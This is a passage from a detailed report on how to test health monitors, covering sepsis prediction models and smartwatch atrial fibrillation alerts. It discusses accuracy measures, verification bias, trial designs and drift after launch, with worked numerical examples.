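The new model performed better than the original. In the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the original model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at the same sensitivity, only 7–14% of patients with an alarm had sepsis. The new model did almost as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

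Dutta and colleagues likewise conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results for antibiotics and cultures fit that conclusion under the definition used to train the model. But when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the area under the curve dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model's accuracy probably still depends partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

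The mix of patients also inflates the overall figure. About two-thirds of the encounters in the Massachusetts trial were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those people had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below seriously ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area under the curve was 0.75. A hospital that wants alarms for its wards should use an accuracy figure for ward patients.

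Tuttle and colleagues found a much lower area under the curve per time point than the others did. They used the untrained version, and they also compared patients at the same hour of their stay before averaging the results. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases in their data began within 12 hours of arrival. If researchers pool all hours, a model's measured accuracy probably rises when it scores new arrivals higher than other patients, but this does little to help staff identify which new arrivals are in danger.

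They also tested an eight-hour pause after each alarm, and the area under the curve fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later, more relevant ones. This is a real danger, but the low score may exaggerate it. If an alarm sounds three hours before sepsis and the monitor then stays silent, scoring every time point counts the silence as a failure, even though staff have already been warned.

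### What a test should report

A single figure for accuracy hides too much, so a developer should publish at least the six measures below.

| Measure | How to count it | Example from the revised Epic model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per event | Share of events with an alarm early enough to act on | At Tufts, 62% of cases had an alarm beforehand, but only about 31% had more than two hours' warning |
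| Alarm burden | Alarms per 100 patient-days, and in the busiest hours | At Tufts, 13.6% of scores reached the threshold in the first two hours of a stay, and 1.7–2.9% later |
| Positive predictive value | Per alarm as well as per patient | At Tufts, 4% per time point and 14.5% per patient |
| Warning time | Median and spread, measured both to the event and to the first sign that staff suspected it | At Emory Healthcare, 1.9 hours before sepsis and 1.4 hours before staff suspected it |
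| Calibration | Stated risk compared with what happened | In Massachusetts, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk |
| Subgroup results | All of the above by age, sex, ethnicity and type of ward | At Tufts, specificity was 99.2% in patients under 34 and 67.8% in those over 69 |

The overall specificity of 87.6% at Tufts would mislead staff on a ward for older patients. As the last row shows, nearly a third of older patients without sepsis would set off an alarm.

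### Why the large watch studies could not measure sensitivity

Researchers can calculate sensitivity only if they know who has the condition, including among people who got no alarm. If people with an alarm are more likely to get the definitive test, the result has verification bias. The three largest studies of watches and atrial fibrillation all have this problem. The table uses figures from Johnson and colleagues and from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*.

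| Study | Participants | Notified | Follow-up offered to people with a notification | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Heart Study | 419,297 | 0.5% | ECG patch for a week, returned by 20.8% | 84% |
| Fitbit Heart Study | 455,699 | 1.0% | ECG patch for a week, returned by 22.4% | 98.2% |
| Huawei Heart Study | 187,912 | 0.23% | Consultation, resting ECG and 24-hour ECG | 91.6% |

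For Apple and Fitbit, the last column covers only alarms raised while the person was also wearing a patch. It is a fair test of those alarms, but the data come from the minority of people who returned a patch, who may differ from those who didn't. None of the three studies used ECG to monitor everyone who received no notification, so the number of cases the watches missed is unknown.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 wearers have atrial fibrillation, and the watch notifies 60 of them and 50 people without it. If researchers give a patch only to those 110 people, they find 60 cases, all of which the watch caught. Its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 60%.

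Giving patches to a random sample of the people without an alarm would remove the bias, but the estimate would be rough. Among 1,000 such people, the researchers could expect to find about four cases. If they found four, the true rate could plausibly be between one and ten per 1,000, which would put the sensitivity anywhere from 37% to 85%.

The Fitbit study's 67.6% detection rate among people with patch-confirmed atrial fibrillation probably overstates the device's sensitivity for all wearers. Everyone in that group had already received at least one notification, so their episodes were probably longer and easier to detect than those of people the device had never notified.

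Hospital studies can have the same bias, though it is harder to see. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that required cultures and antibiotics, so they could not count the patients who most need a monitor, those whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated.

### Studies in which everyone wears a reference device

Verification bias disappears if every participant has a reference device, whether or not the watch raises an alarm. In FIND-AF 2 Watch, participants had recently had a stroke and already had an implanted heart monitor. According to CenterWatch's *SmartWatch-driven AF Detection in Stroke Patients*, researchers gave them either an Apple Watch or a PulseOn device to wear for 12 weeks. The researchers could then compare each episode the implant recorded with what the watch did.

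Uhe presented the results in October 2026, and HCPLive reported them in November. Sensitivity depended on how long an episode lasted and how long people wore the device, and people wore it longer if they charged it less often. The researchers found no significant difference between the two devices, but only 60 people were randomised to wear one of them, far too few to show that the devices are equally good. HCPLive's report gives no percentage for sensitivity.

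*WATCH AFib* (Penkert, Härtl and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger German study, planned for 400 people who have had an unexplained or transient stroke. All participants have an implanted recorder and wear a Withings ScanWatch for six months, and cardiologists review the data from both. The main result will be sensitivity and specificity per patient. The researchers will also report them per episode and per hour of usable recording, which should show whether the watch misses cases because of its software or because it has no data.

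These designs measure sensitivity in people at high risk, and the result may not apply to a typical buyer. A similar study of healthy 40-year-olds would be hard to justify, since few would agree to an implant and very few would have atrial fibrillation. It would be more realistic to put patches on a large random sample of them.

### Choosing the reference standard

The reference standard is the test or definition that researchers treat as the truth. For atrial fibrillation, the strictest is an implanted recorder.

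No device can confirm sepsis, so researchers rely on definitions. Dutta and colleagues applied three common ones to the same 198,494 encounters. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of them under Sepsis-3, which is usual in research, 1.2% under the definition behind American hospital quality reports, and 2.0% under the one designed for public health surveillance. The area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. It was highest under the quality-report definition, but only 6.8% of alarms were correct at the threshold the researchers chose, compared with 11.4% under Sepsis-3. A seller could therefore pick the definition that gives the best result on either measure and still report it truthfully.

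Whether an alarm counts as early also depends on the definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. If that holds on real wards, a monitor with a median warning time of 3.4 hours would often raise its alarm hours after a doctor would have wanted to treat. Sepsis may be easier to recognise in written cases than at the bedside, but the gap is large enough that developers should ask clinicians when they would have acted.

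### Poor recordings and missing data

Researchers often drop recordings that the software can't read, which makes a monitor look more accurate than it will be in use. In the studies that Barrera and colleagues pooled, the share of low-quality recordings ranged from 1% to 88%. If a watch detects 95% of cases in readable recordings but can't read a fifth of the recordings, it detects 76% of cases overall. Barrera and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that small studies with disappointing results may never have been published.

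Hospital studies exclude patients too. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out people who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because early scores without one are unreliable. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as missed cases would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The WATCH AFib protocol handles missing recordings well. Its main analysis counts them as no alarm, and a second analysis uses only the times when the watch was recording. The difference can be large. In the study by Wasserlauf and colleagues, counting the episodes that occurred while the Apple Watch was off the wrist lowers its sensitivity from 60% to 30%. A buyer needs the 30% figure, while an engineer trying to improve the software needs the 60% figure.

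### How many events a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of events, not on how many healthy people take part. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 370 events. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, getting that many events takes more than 12,000 admissions. A small hospital with ten cases a month would need a three-year silent trial, so it would do better to pool data with similar hospitals.

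WATCH AFib needs 400 participants to find 40 with atrial fibrillation. Based on an earlier study, the researchers expect a sensitivity above 99%, in which case 40 cases would be enough to rule out a sensitivity below about 90%. But if the watch detected only 28 of the 40, or 70%, the plausible range would be about 53% to 83%. Developers should therefore plan for a lower sensitivity as well as the one they expect.

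Accuracy is harder to measure in subgroups because they contain fewer events. The Tufts data included 7,647 hospitalisations of people under 34, but only 54 of them involved sepsis. Measured sensitivity in that group was 35%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 49%.

### Reporting guidelines

Two checklists list what a published test should report. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, covers studies that develop or test prediction models, such as a monitor that warns of sepsis hours ahead. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as tests of whether a watch can detect atrial fibrillation as it happens. Researchers following either checklist should describe who took part, how they defined the condition and how they handled missing data. A buyer can use the relevant checklist to see what a manufacturer has left out.

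Two studies can follow the same checklist and still not be comparable. Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both followed TRIPOD+AI, but Wong's group fixed sensitivity at 60%, while Dutta's group highlighted a threshold with 82% sensitivity. However, Dutta's group also published results for other thresholds. At 60% sensitivity, 20% of their patients with an alarm had sepsis, which is in the middle of the 13–26% range that Wong's group found.

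## Testing whether the alarms improve health

Even an accurate monitor may leave patients no better off. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of the 2,353 hospital patients with an alarm died, compared with 1.2% of the 17,678 without one, so the monitor was identifying people in real danger. But patients with an alarm died or moved to intensive care about as often whether or not their nurse was told about it.

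### Why an accurate alarm can change nothing

An alarm saves a life only if staff did not already know about the danger, somebody acts on the alarm, and the action works. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 ward patients would die without a monitor, and the monitor raises an early alarm for 180 of them. Staff are already treating 90 of the 180, as was often the case when the original Epic Sepsis Model raised an alarm. They act on 60 of the other 90 alarms, and acting early saves one in ten of those patients. The monitor has a sensitivity of 60%, but it prevents only six of the 300 deaths, or 2%.

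Raising the model's sensitivity to 80% would save only two more people, while a treatment that worked twice as well would save six more.

Small effects like this are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 300 to 294 per 10,000, researchers would need about 2.5 million patients. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found 28 randomised trials, but only six, with a total of 13,716 patients or admissions, were similar enough for the main analysis of deaths. The estimated odds of death were 22% higher with predictive models than with usual care, with a plausible range from 39% lower to 131% higher. The estimates for simple rules and for continuous monitoring were more favourable, but also compatible with a large benefit or a substantial harm.

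### How researchers compare patients with and without alarms

The simplest design randomises individual patients. The monitor scores everyone, but staff see the alarms for only half of them. The same staff look after both groups, which can bias the result. A nurse who gets an alarm for one patient may also start checking a patient in the no-alarm group more closely, which hides some of the benefit. Or the nurse may have less time for that second patient, which makes the alarms look better than they are.

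A cluster trial randomises whole wards or hospitals, so each nurse works under one set of rules. But patients on the same ward share staff and tend to have similar illnesses, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per ward, and the ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) measures how alike patients on the same ward are. With 350 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is about 4.5, so the 350 patients provide about as much information as 78 independent patients. Patients also move between wards, which makes the comparison less clear.

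In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without alarms, and the wards switch them on in random order until all have them. Hospitals like this design because no ward goes without them permanently. But most patients with alarms come from the later months, when other things may have changed. In the invented example below, alarms cut deaths by a fifth, but an epidemic makes the second year more dangerous for everyone.

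| Period | Deaths without alarms | Deaths with alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 105 of 3,000 (3.5%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
| Second year | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 132 of 3,000 (4.4%) |
| Both years | 160 of 4,000 (4.0%) | 160 of 4,000 (4.0%) |

The benefit appears in comparisons within each year but not in the totals. Researchers therefore have to adjust for time, and their result depends on how well they do so.

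A before-and-after study compares a hospital's results before and after it starts using the alarm. It is cheap, but any other change around the same time can look like an effect of the alarm. An interrupted time series is a better version. Researchers extend the earlier trend forward and check whether the results depart from it after the alarm is introduced.

### SCREEN's fall in deaths after adjustment

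SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021, published in *JAMA* in 2025. It tested a simple rule with no machine learning. The alarm sounded if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a changed mental state. Nurses and doctors then had a structured sepsis assessment to complete. The same rule ran silently on wards that had not yet switched to the alarm.

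According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of 29,442 patients with the alarms died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 patients without them. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alarms (plausible range 7% to 23%).

The adjustment may well be right, because the trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic and 11.8% of patients in the alarm group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. More of them also had weakened immune systems. But only 14.6% of patients in the alarm group met the rule for raising an alarm, compared with 17.6% in the other group. Alarms can't affect whether a patient meets the rule for the first time, so by this measure the alarm group was less ill.

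The size of the effect is also hard to explain. By the trial's estimate, the alarms averted one death for every 206 patients, or about 143 deaths in the alarm group. Among patients who met the rule, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours with the alarms and 6.8% without them, a difference of about 330 patients. About 370 more received new antibiotics at some point during their stay. If these treatments explained the result, they would have saved one life for every two or three extra patients treated, which is hard to believe. Staff may have helped in ways not counted here, such as checking patients more often, but the true benefit is probably smaller than 15%.

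The trial also found signs of harm. Infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can take hold after antibiotics, affected 0.6% of patients with the alarms and 0.5% without them, and the adjusted odds were 30% higher with the alarms (range 3% to 65%). The adjusted odds were also 20% higher for starting dialysis or similar treatment and 24% higher for an emergency call for the resuscitation team. Some patients may have needed dialysis only because they survived long enough, but that can't explain the extra gut infections. However, new drug-resistant bacteria were slightly less common with the alarms.

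### CONCERN and the nurses' record-keeping

Nurses worried about a patient tend to check on that patient more often and write more notes. CONCERN, a machine learning system, looks for these patterns in the hospital record and estimates the risk that the patient will get worse within 24 hours. It shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. CONCERN's lead researcher, Sarah Rossetti, describes the aim as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team" in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

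Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 wards and intensive-care units in four American hospitals. Half of the units showed the system's icon, and all units kept their hospital's existing rules for responding to patients who got worse. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The death rate was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which reported on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

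Part of that gap arose because more of the units without the icon were intensive-care units (12 of 37, compared with 9 of 37 with the icon), where patients are more likely to die. After adjustment for this and other differences, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon (range 22% to 47%).

Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there did not count as a death. Unexpected moves to intensive care were 25% more common with the icon, which could explain part of the drop in deaths but not all of it. At the rates in the other units, the units with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 unexpected moves. They actually had 181 deaths and 505 moves. Even if all 58 extra patients who moved had later died, they would account for less than half of the difference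 of 133 deaths.

A second problem, which is harder to quantify, is that the researchers excluded patients whose do-not-resuscitate order came before any serious event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such an order with dying patients, the researchers would have excluded more of those patients from the icon group, and its death rate would have fallen without anyone living longer.

The researchers have also corrected one of the main results. They first reported that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter with the icon, but Yin and colleagues give the corrected figure as 4%. CONCERN is still the strongest evidence that a machine learning monitor can reduce deaths on hospital wards, but another group of hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on a one-third reduction in deaths.

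### A continuous display with no clear benefit

Researchers at the University of Virginia tested a screen that showed staff how heart patients' risk was changing. The software combined live data from bedside heart monitors with models of imminent emergencies (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*). The team published its results in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (2026). In the protocol for a later trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that the display did not improve patients' outcomes.

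The display may still have been useful despite this result. Yin and colleagues report that staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds that had it. The researchers stopped following patients who changed beds, so the beds without a display lost some of their sickest patients before anything happened to them. This would make those beds look safer than they were. The moves also suggest that staff valued the display, although that isn't evidence that it helped anyone.

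A trial can reduce this problem by analysing all patients in the group of their first bed, even if they move later. This keeps the groups comparable, but it dilutes the measured effect if many patients move. Randomising whole wards would make such moves less common.

### A warning based on the ECG

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covers 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. Software read patients' ECGs and estimated their risk of dying. In one group, doctors received a report and a warning about each high-risk patient. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The risk of death was 17% lower, but the plausible range is 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small.

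The benefit appeared mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, as expected if the warnings caused it, and those patients also received more intensive care. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the warning group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. That is a reduction of 93%, with an uncertainty range of 44% to 99%. It looks too good, because few treatments for hospital patients work that well. The researchers say it is not yet fully clear how the warnings reduced deaths, so another hospital can't know which part of the response to copy.

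### Sepsis alarms in English hospitals

Most hospitals introduce alarms without a trial. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) found that 59 of 85 English hospital trusts with electronic records had a digital sepsis alarm. Most used the National Early Warning Score, and the researchers found no sign that any used machine learning.

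They then used an interrupted time series to study about 608,000 patients with infections that can lead to sepsis, at three trusts. Two had introduced a digital alarm and the third a paper screening tool. Death rates were lower at all three afterwards. Once they allowed for earlier trends and changes in the mix of patients, only one trust, which had a digital alarm, showed a clear overall fall, with the odds of death down 14% (range 5% to 21%). At the other two, deaths appeared to fall among older patients but not younger ones.

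At the trust where deaths clearly fell, deaths had been rising before the alarm was introduced. Managers are more likely to introduce something new when results are bad, and unusually bad results often improve anyway. But there was no similar fall in deaths among patients with bleeding in the upper gut, whom a sepsis alarm should not help. Death rates also changed when hospitals introduced electronic records, so the alarm may not have caused the whole fall.

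If each trust had looked only at its own figures before and after, all three would have concluded that their new alarm or paper tool saved lives.

### What the TREWS results can and can't show

The main evidence that the sepsis monitor TREWS saves lives comes from an observational study of 590,736 patients at five American hospitals. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alarm came before they received antibiotics. According to AI CERTs, deaths were 18.7% lower among those whose alarm a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

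The two groups may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with the alarm. Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and another 1,000 have sepsis that is hard to recognise, of whom 20% die. Confirming an alarm promptly does not affect whether any of them die. If doctors promptly confirm 800 of the obvious cases and 400 of the others, 13.3% of the patients with a prompt confirmation die, compared with 17.5% of the rest. The death rate is 24% lower in the first group only because a larger share of its patients have obvious sepsis.

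The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a hospital record may not show why a doctor hesitated or how busy the ward was. The bias could also run the other way if doctors hurried to the sickest patients. Every patient in the comparison had an alarm, so even perfect adjustment would show only the value of a quick response, not how many of these patients would have been treated just as quickly without TREWS.

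In a Korean study of a monitor called DeepCARS, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 ward patients had an alarm. Staff reassessed or treated about half of them within 24 hours. Of those patients, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the others. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alarm, before anyone came, would count among the others. Patients could only get a response if they hadn't already had an arrest, which makes the response look protective, a problem known as immortal time bias.

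A fairer comparison includes everyone whose score reached the threshold, whether or not staff responded. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* compared such patients at hospitals that already had the Kaiser Permanente monitor with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* likewise used the staggered introduction of DeepCARS at three smaller Korean hospitals. Across 164,761 admissions, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% (range 4% to 35%). Neither study was randomised, so both are more open to bias.

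DeepCARS is now being tested in a randomised trial too. Kim and colleagues, some of whom work for VUNO, the company that makes it, finished recruiting at four Korean hospitals in March 2026 and expect results in 2027. They assumed that 6.7% of patients with an alarm would have a cardiac arrest under usual care, more than three times the 2.07% in the earlier study. If the real rate is close to 2%, the trial would need more than three times as many patients to detect the same relative benefit, and a negative result would be weak evidence that the alarms don't help.

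### What the FDA cleared

The FDA cleared TREWS for sale on April 30, 2026, under the name Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) confirms that they are the same system. The FDA based its decision on finding the device "substantially equivalent" to an older sepsis product, and the published summary reports accuracy, not patients' outcomes. The clearance is therefore not evidence for the headline's claim that the system reduces deaths.

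The accuracy study covered 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. TREWS raised an alarm in 185 of the 233 visits that involved sepsis, a sensitivity of 79.4% (range 74.2% to 84.6%). Its specificity was 89.5%. The company had set a target in advance that the bottom of the range for each measure should be above 80%, and the device missed this target for sensitivity. The FDA accepted the device based on the evidence as a whole, including the results for individual alarms, 11.7% of which were correct.

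An alarm could count as correct even if it came after sepsis had begun, provided it was close enough in time. The study therefore doesn't show how much earlier TREWS detects sepsis than staff do. Finding out whether TREWS saves lives still requires a randomised trial, preferably run by people outside Bayesian Health. Scientific American reports that Suchi Saria, who led the research on TREWS at Johns Hopkins, founded the company.

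### Why some alarms may have worked

The trials do not fit well with the explanation researchers often give for the mixed results, which is that an alarm improves health only if a response is required and a particular person has to carry it out.

| Trial | What the risk estimate used | How staff learned of it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Three vital signs | Alarm with a structured assessment | 15% lower, only after adjustment |
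| CONCERN | Nurses' record-keeping | Coloured icon, no new response rules | 36% lower after adjustment |
| AI-ECG | ECG | Report and warning to the doctor | 17% lower |
| Virginia | Live heart-monitor data | Continuous display | No improvement |

SCREEN required an assessment and may have reduced deaths, but CONCERN reported a larger reduction without requiring anyone to do anything new. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, the software sent alarms for some patients straight to a rapid response team and hid the alarms for the rest. Having a named responder made little difference to how many of the 571 patients moved to intensive care. The rate was 17.8% among those whose alarms reached the team and 18.2% among the rest, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

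A more promising explanation is that alarms help when they give staff new information. Doctors may not notice that a nurse has started checking a patient every hour, and they may not be able to see a risk of death in an ECG that looks ordinary. In the English study, the trust with the clear fall in deaths was the one whose alarm used blood results as well as vital signs. SCREEN and the Virginia display fit this explanation less well, because SCREEN's rule relied on three signs that staff had recorded themselves, while the Virginia display gave staff estimates they could not have worked out in their heads.

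The burden that alarms place on staff could also matter. CONCERN's icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and nurses acknowledged 73% of SCREEN's alarms, a high rate for a hospital alarm. Honeyford and colleagues interviewed 22 staff members and found that the conditions that seemed to help included a round-the-clock emergency team and few competing alarms. Experienced staff and those in intensive care found the alarms less useful, probably because they would have spotted the problem anyway.

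These explanations are all hypotheses. The trials differ in patients, countries and methods as well as alarms, and there are too few to separate the causes. Yin and colleagues found no trial that directly compared rules, predictive models and continuous monitoring. A hospital group could test the explanations by randomising wards to four versions of one monitor: an icon alone, an icon with a required bedside check, an interrupting alarm alone, and an interrupting alarm with the check. Yin and colleagues want researchers to record how soon someone reaches the bedside, whether the alarm changes treatment, and why staff don't respond. Those records would show at which step an alarm failed.

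### How to test a consumer monitor

A watch maker can run a better trial than most hospitals because its software can hide alarms from some wearers. Everyone in the trial would wear the same watch and get a risk score, but only half would have notifications switched on, which would isolate the effect of the alarm. In the EQUAL trial of atrial fibrillation, by contrast, the comparison group had no study watch, so the results combine the effects of the notifications with those of the ECGs that wearers chose to record.

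Hiding alarms raises an ethical problem because the company would be withholding warnings from participants. This would be indefensible for a lost pulse, but it is defensible for high blood pressure if participants agree to it, the trial lasts no more than a year, and everyone gets a cuff reading at the end.

The hidden scores also allow a much smaller trial. Suppose that 1,000 people use Apple's hypertension feature and 300 of them have the condition. About 123 would get a correct alarm and 54 a false one. If half of those 123 people start treatment and their blood pressure falls by 10 points, the average across all 1,000 wearers falls by only 0.6 points. With a typical spread of 15 points between people, a trial would need roughly 19,000 wearers to detect that difference. If the researchers instead compare only the people in each group whose scores reached the threshold, the average fall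 is about 3.5 points, and about 3,300 wearers would be enough.

The trial should still follow everyone, because harms can occur in people who benefit from nothing.

| Whom to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Strokes, heart attacks and deaths; appointments, tests and procedures; side effects of treatment; anxiety at set times |
| People whose score reached the threshold | Confirmed diagnoses; treatment started and continued; tests that found nothing; anxiety in the following week and months later |
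| People whose score never reached it | Blood pressure checks during the year; time from new symptoms to seeking help; hypertension found at the final check |

Researchers should collect data on appointments and tests from health records where possible, because people who remember a frightening notification may also remember the appointments that followed it better than other people remember theirs. Both groups should receive the anxiety questionnaires on the same schedule. Otherwise, the researchers can't tell worry about the alarm from ordinary worry about health.

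Researchers can use the people in the last row to detect false reassurance. An alarm can't affect whether someone's score reaches the threshold for the first time, so the people who never reach it are comparable in the two groups. They differ only in whether they believe the watch would have warned them. If those with notifications switched on have fewer blood pressure checks, it is probably because getting no alarm reassured them.

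Detecting this harm requires more people than detecting the benefit. Suppose half of the people with notifications off have their blood pressure checked during the year, and having notifications on but getting no alarm lowers that to 47%. The researchers would then need about 8,700 people without alarms, or about 10,600 wearers in all. A trial of 3,300 wearers could therefore show that alarms lower blood pressure in the people who get them, but miss that some of the others skip a blood pressure check because they got no alarm.

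## Watching the monitor after launch and deciding who may change it

A trial tests a monitor with the patients, sensors and treatments of its time. These all change afterwards, so a threshold that was right at launch can become wrong even if no one adjusts it.

### Why a threshold goes out of date

New patients change the base rate. If a watch becomes cheaper and younger people buy it, its alarms will be right less often. A new sensor can shift every score by a few points, and so can a software update that filters the signal differently. In a hospital, an update to the record system may delay the blood results that a model relies on.

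Better treatment changes the threshold. A new drug that doubles the benefit of a correct alarm would lower the threshold probability in the earlier example from 4.8% to 2.4%. A monitor still set at 4.8% would then fail to alert some people who would benefit from an alarm.

Sepsis alarms early in the COVID-19 pandemic show how fast this can happen. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alarms from the original Epic Sepsis Model, whose accuracy was already in doubt. They used the same threshold throughout and counted at most one alarm per patient per day.

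| Week | Patients in hospital | Alarms per day | Patients with an alarm each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the patients missing from the count had set off an alarm, the share of patients with an alarm would have reached only 14% in the third week. The other 410 alarms a day came from an increase in alarms among the patients who stayed or arrived.

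The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alarms three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses reported getting too many. This may have been the right decision, but the researchers did not measure the alarms' accuracy, so it isn't clear how many useful ones the hospital lost. Even correct alarms could have caused problems, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alarms for bacterial infections, and that response may not suit patients with a virus.

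### When a successful alarm looks false

If a patient is treated after a nurse answers an alarm and the event never happens, the record shows an alarm with no event, just as it would for a false alarm. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues call this "confounding medical interventions" in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022).

In the example below, 50 of 1,000 patients would get worse without treatment. The monitor raises an alarm for 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Staff then treat all 100.

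| | Treatment does nothing | Treatment prevents half of events | Treatment prevents nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after an alarm | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Events without an alarm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alarms that seem right | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The monitor is equally accurate in all three cases, but it appears least accurate where it helps patients most. A hospital that judged it by these records might switch it off. Retraining the model on them could be worse, because the new version would learn that patients whose risk is 40% without early treatment have a risk of only 4%. It would stop raising alarms for them, staff would stop treating them early, and the events would return.

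The monitor can also seem more accurate than it is. If tired staff stop answering alarms, more of the patients with alarms get worse, so a larger share of the alarms seem right. Managers could then mistake alarm fatigue for an improvement in the software.

Treatment also affects the number of alarms. According to *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020), counts from a silent trial only show what happens when alarms can't influence the patient. A patient with four hidden alarms might have had only one if a doctor had seen the first and started treatment. A silent trial can therefore overstate the workload, as well as miss the problems of live use.

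### Three ways to recover the true accuracy

The most reliable remedy is to withhold a small random share of alarms and see what happens to those patients. In the example, about 40% of them would get worse, however well treatment works for everyone else. To estimate that 40% to within ten percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 90 alarms. About 36 of those patients would get worse, and if early treatment prevents half of such cases, sending the alarms would have spared 18 of them. Staff would notice some of these patients anyway, which reduces the harm but also makes the estimate less accurate.

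The ethical objection is that these 18 people, who probably never agreed to it, suffer so that the hospital can improve care for others. The objection grows stronger as the evidence for the alarms improves, so it is weakest for monitors that have never been shown to help, which includes most of them. A hospital using one of these should probably run a proper trial with ethical review instead of quietly hiding alarms.

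A hospital can more easily defend withholding alarms only from patients whose risk is close to the threshold. If it set the threshold by weighing harms, acting on an alarm near that level of risk does about as much harm as good, so those patients lose little on average. The result would show whether the threshold is still in the right place, but not whether alarms for the sickest patients are still accurate.

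The second remedy is to estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment, by comparing treated patients with similar patients whom staff did not treat. This works only if the record shows why staff treated some patients and not others. Suppose 100 patients have alarms, and 40 of them would get worse without treatment. Staff treat 80 and leave 20 alone because they look well, and two of those 20 get worse. If the record doesn't show that the 20 looked well, analysts could estimate the risk without treatment at 10% instead of 40%.

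Feng and colleagues developed a version of CUSUM, the running total described earlier, that tracks a model's performance while allowing for treatment. They tried it on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from the pandemic. In their simulations, trusting a model too much could delay the discovery that it had got worse. If staff treat everyone with a high score, they can't see what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

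In the third approach, clinicians read a sample of cases and judge whether each patient was in danger before treatment began. They should not see the score, and the sample should include patients who had no alarm. Reviewers disagree, and an event that never happened is hard to judge. But a review can reveal what the other methods can't, such as a loose sensor or an alarm about a problem that staff had been treating for hours.

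### A watch list, and when to act on it

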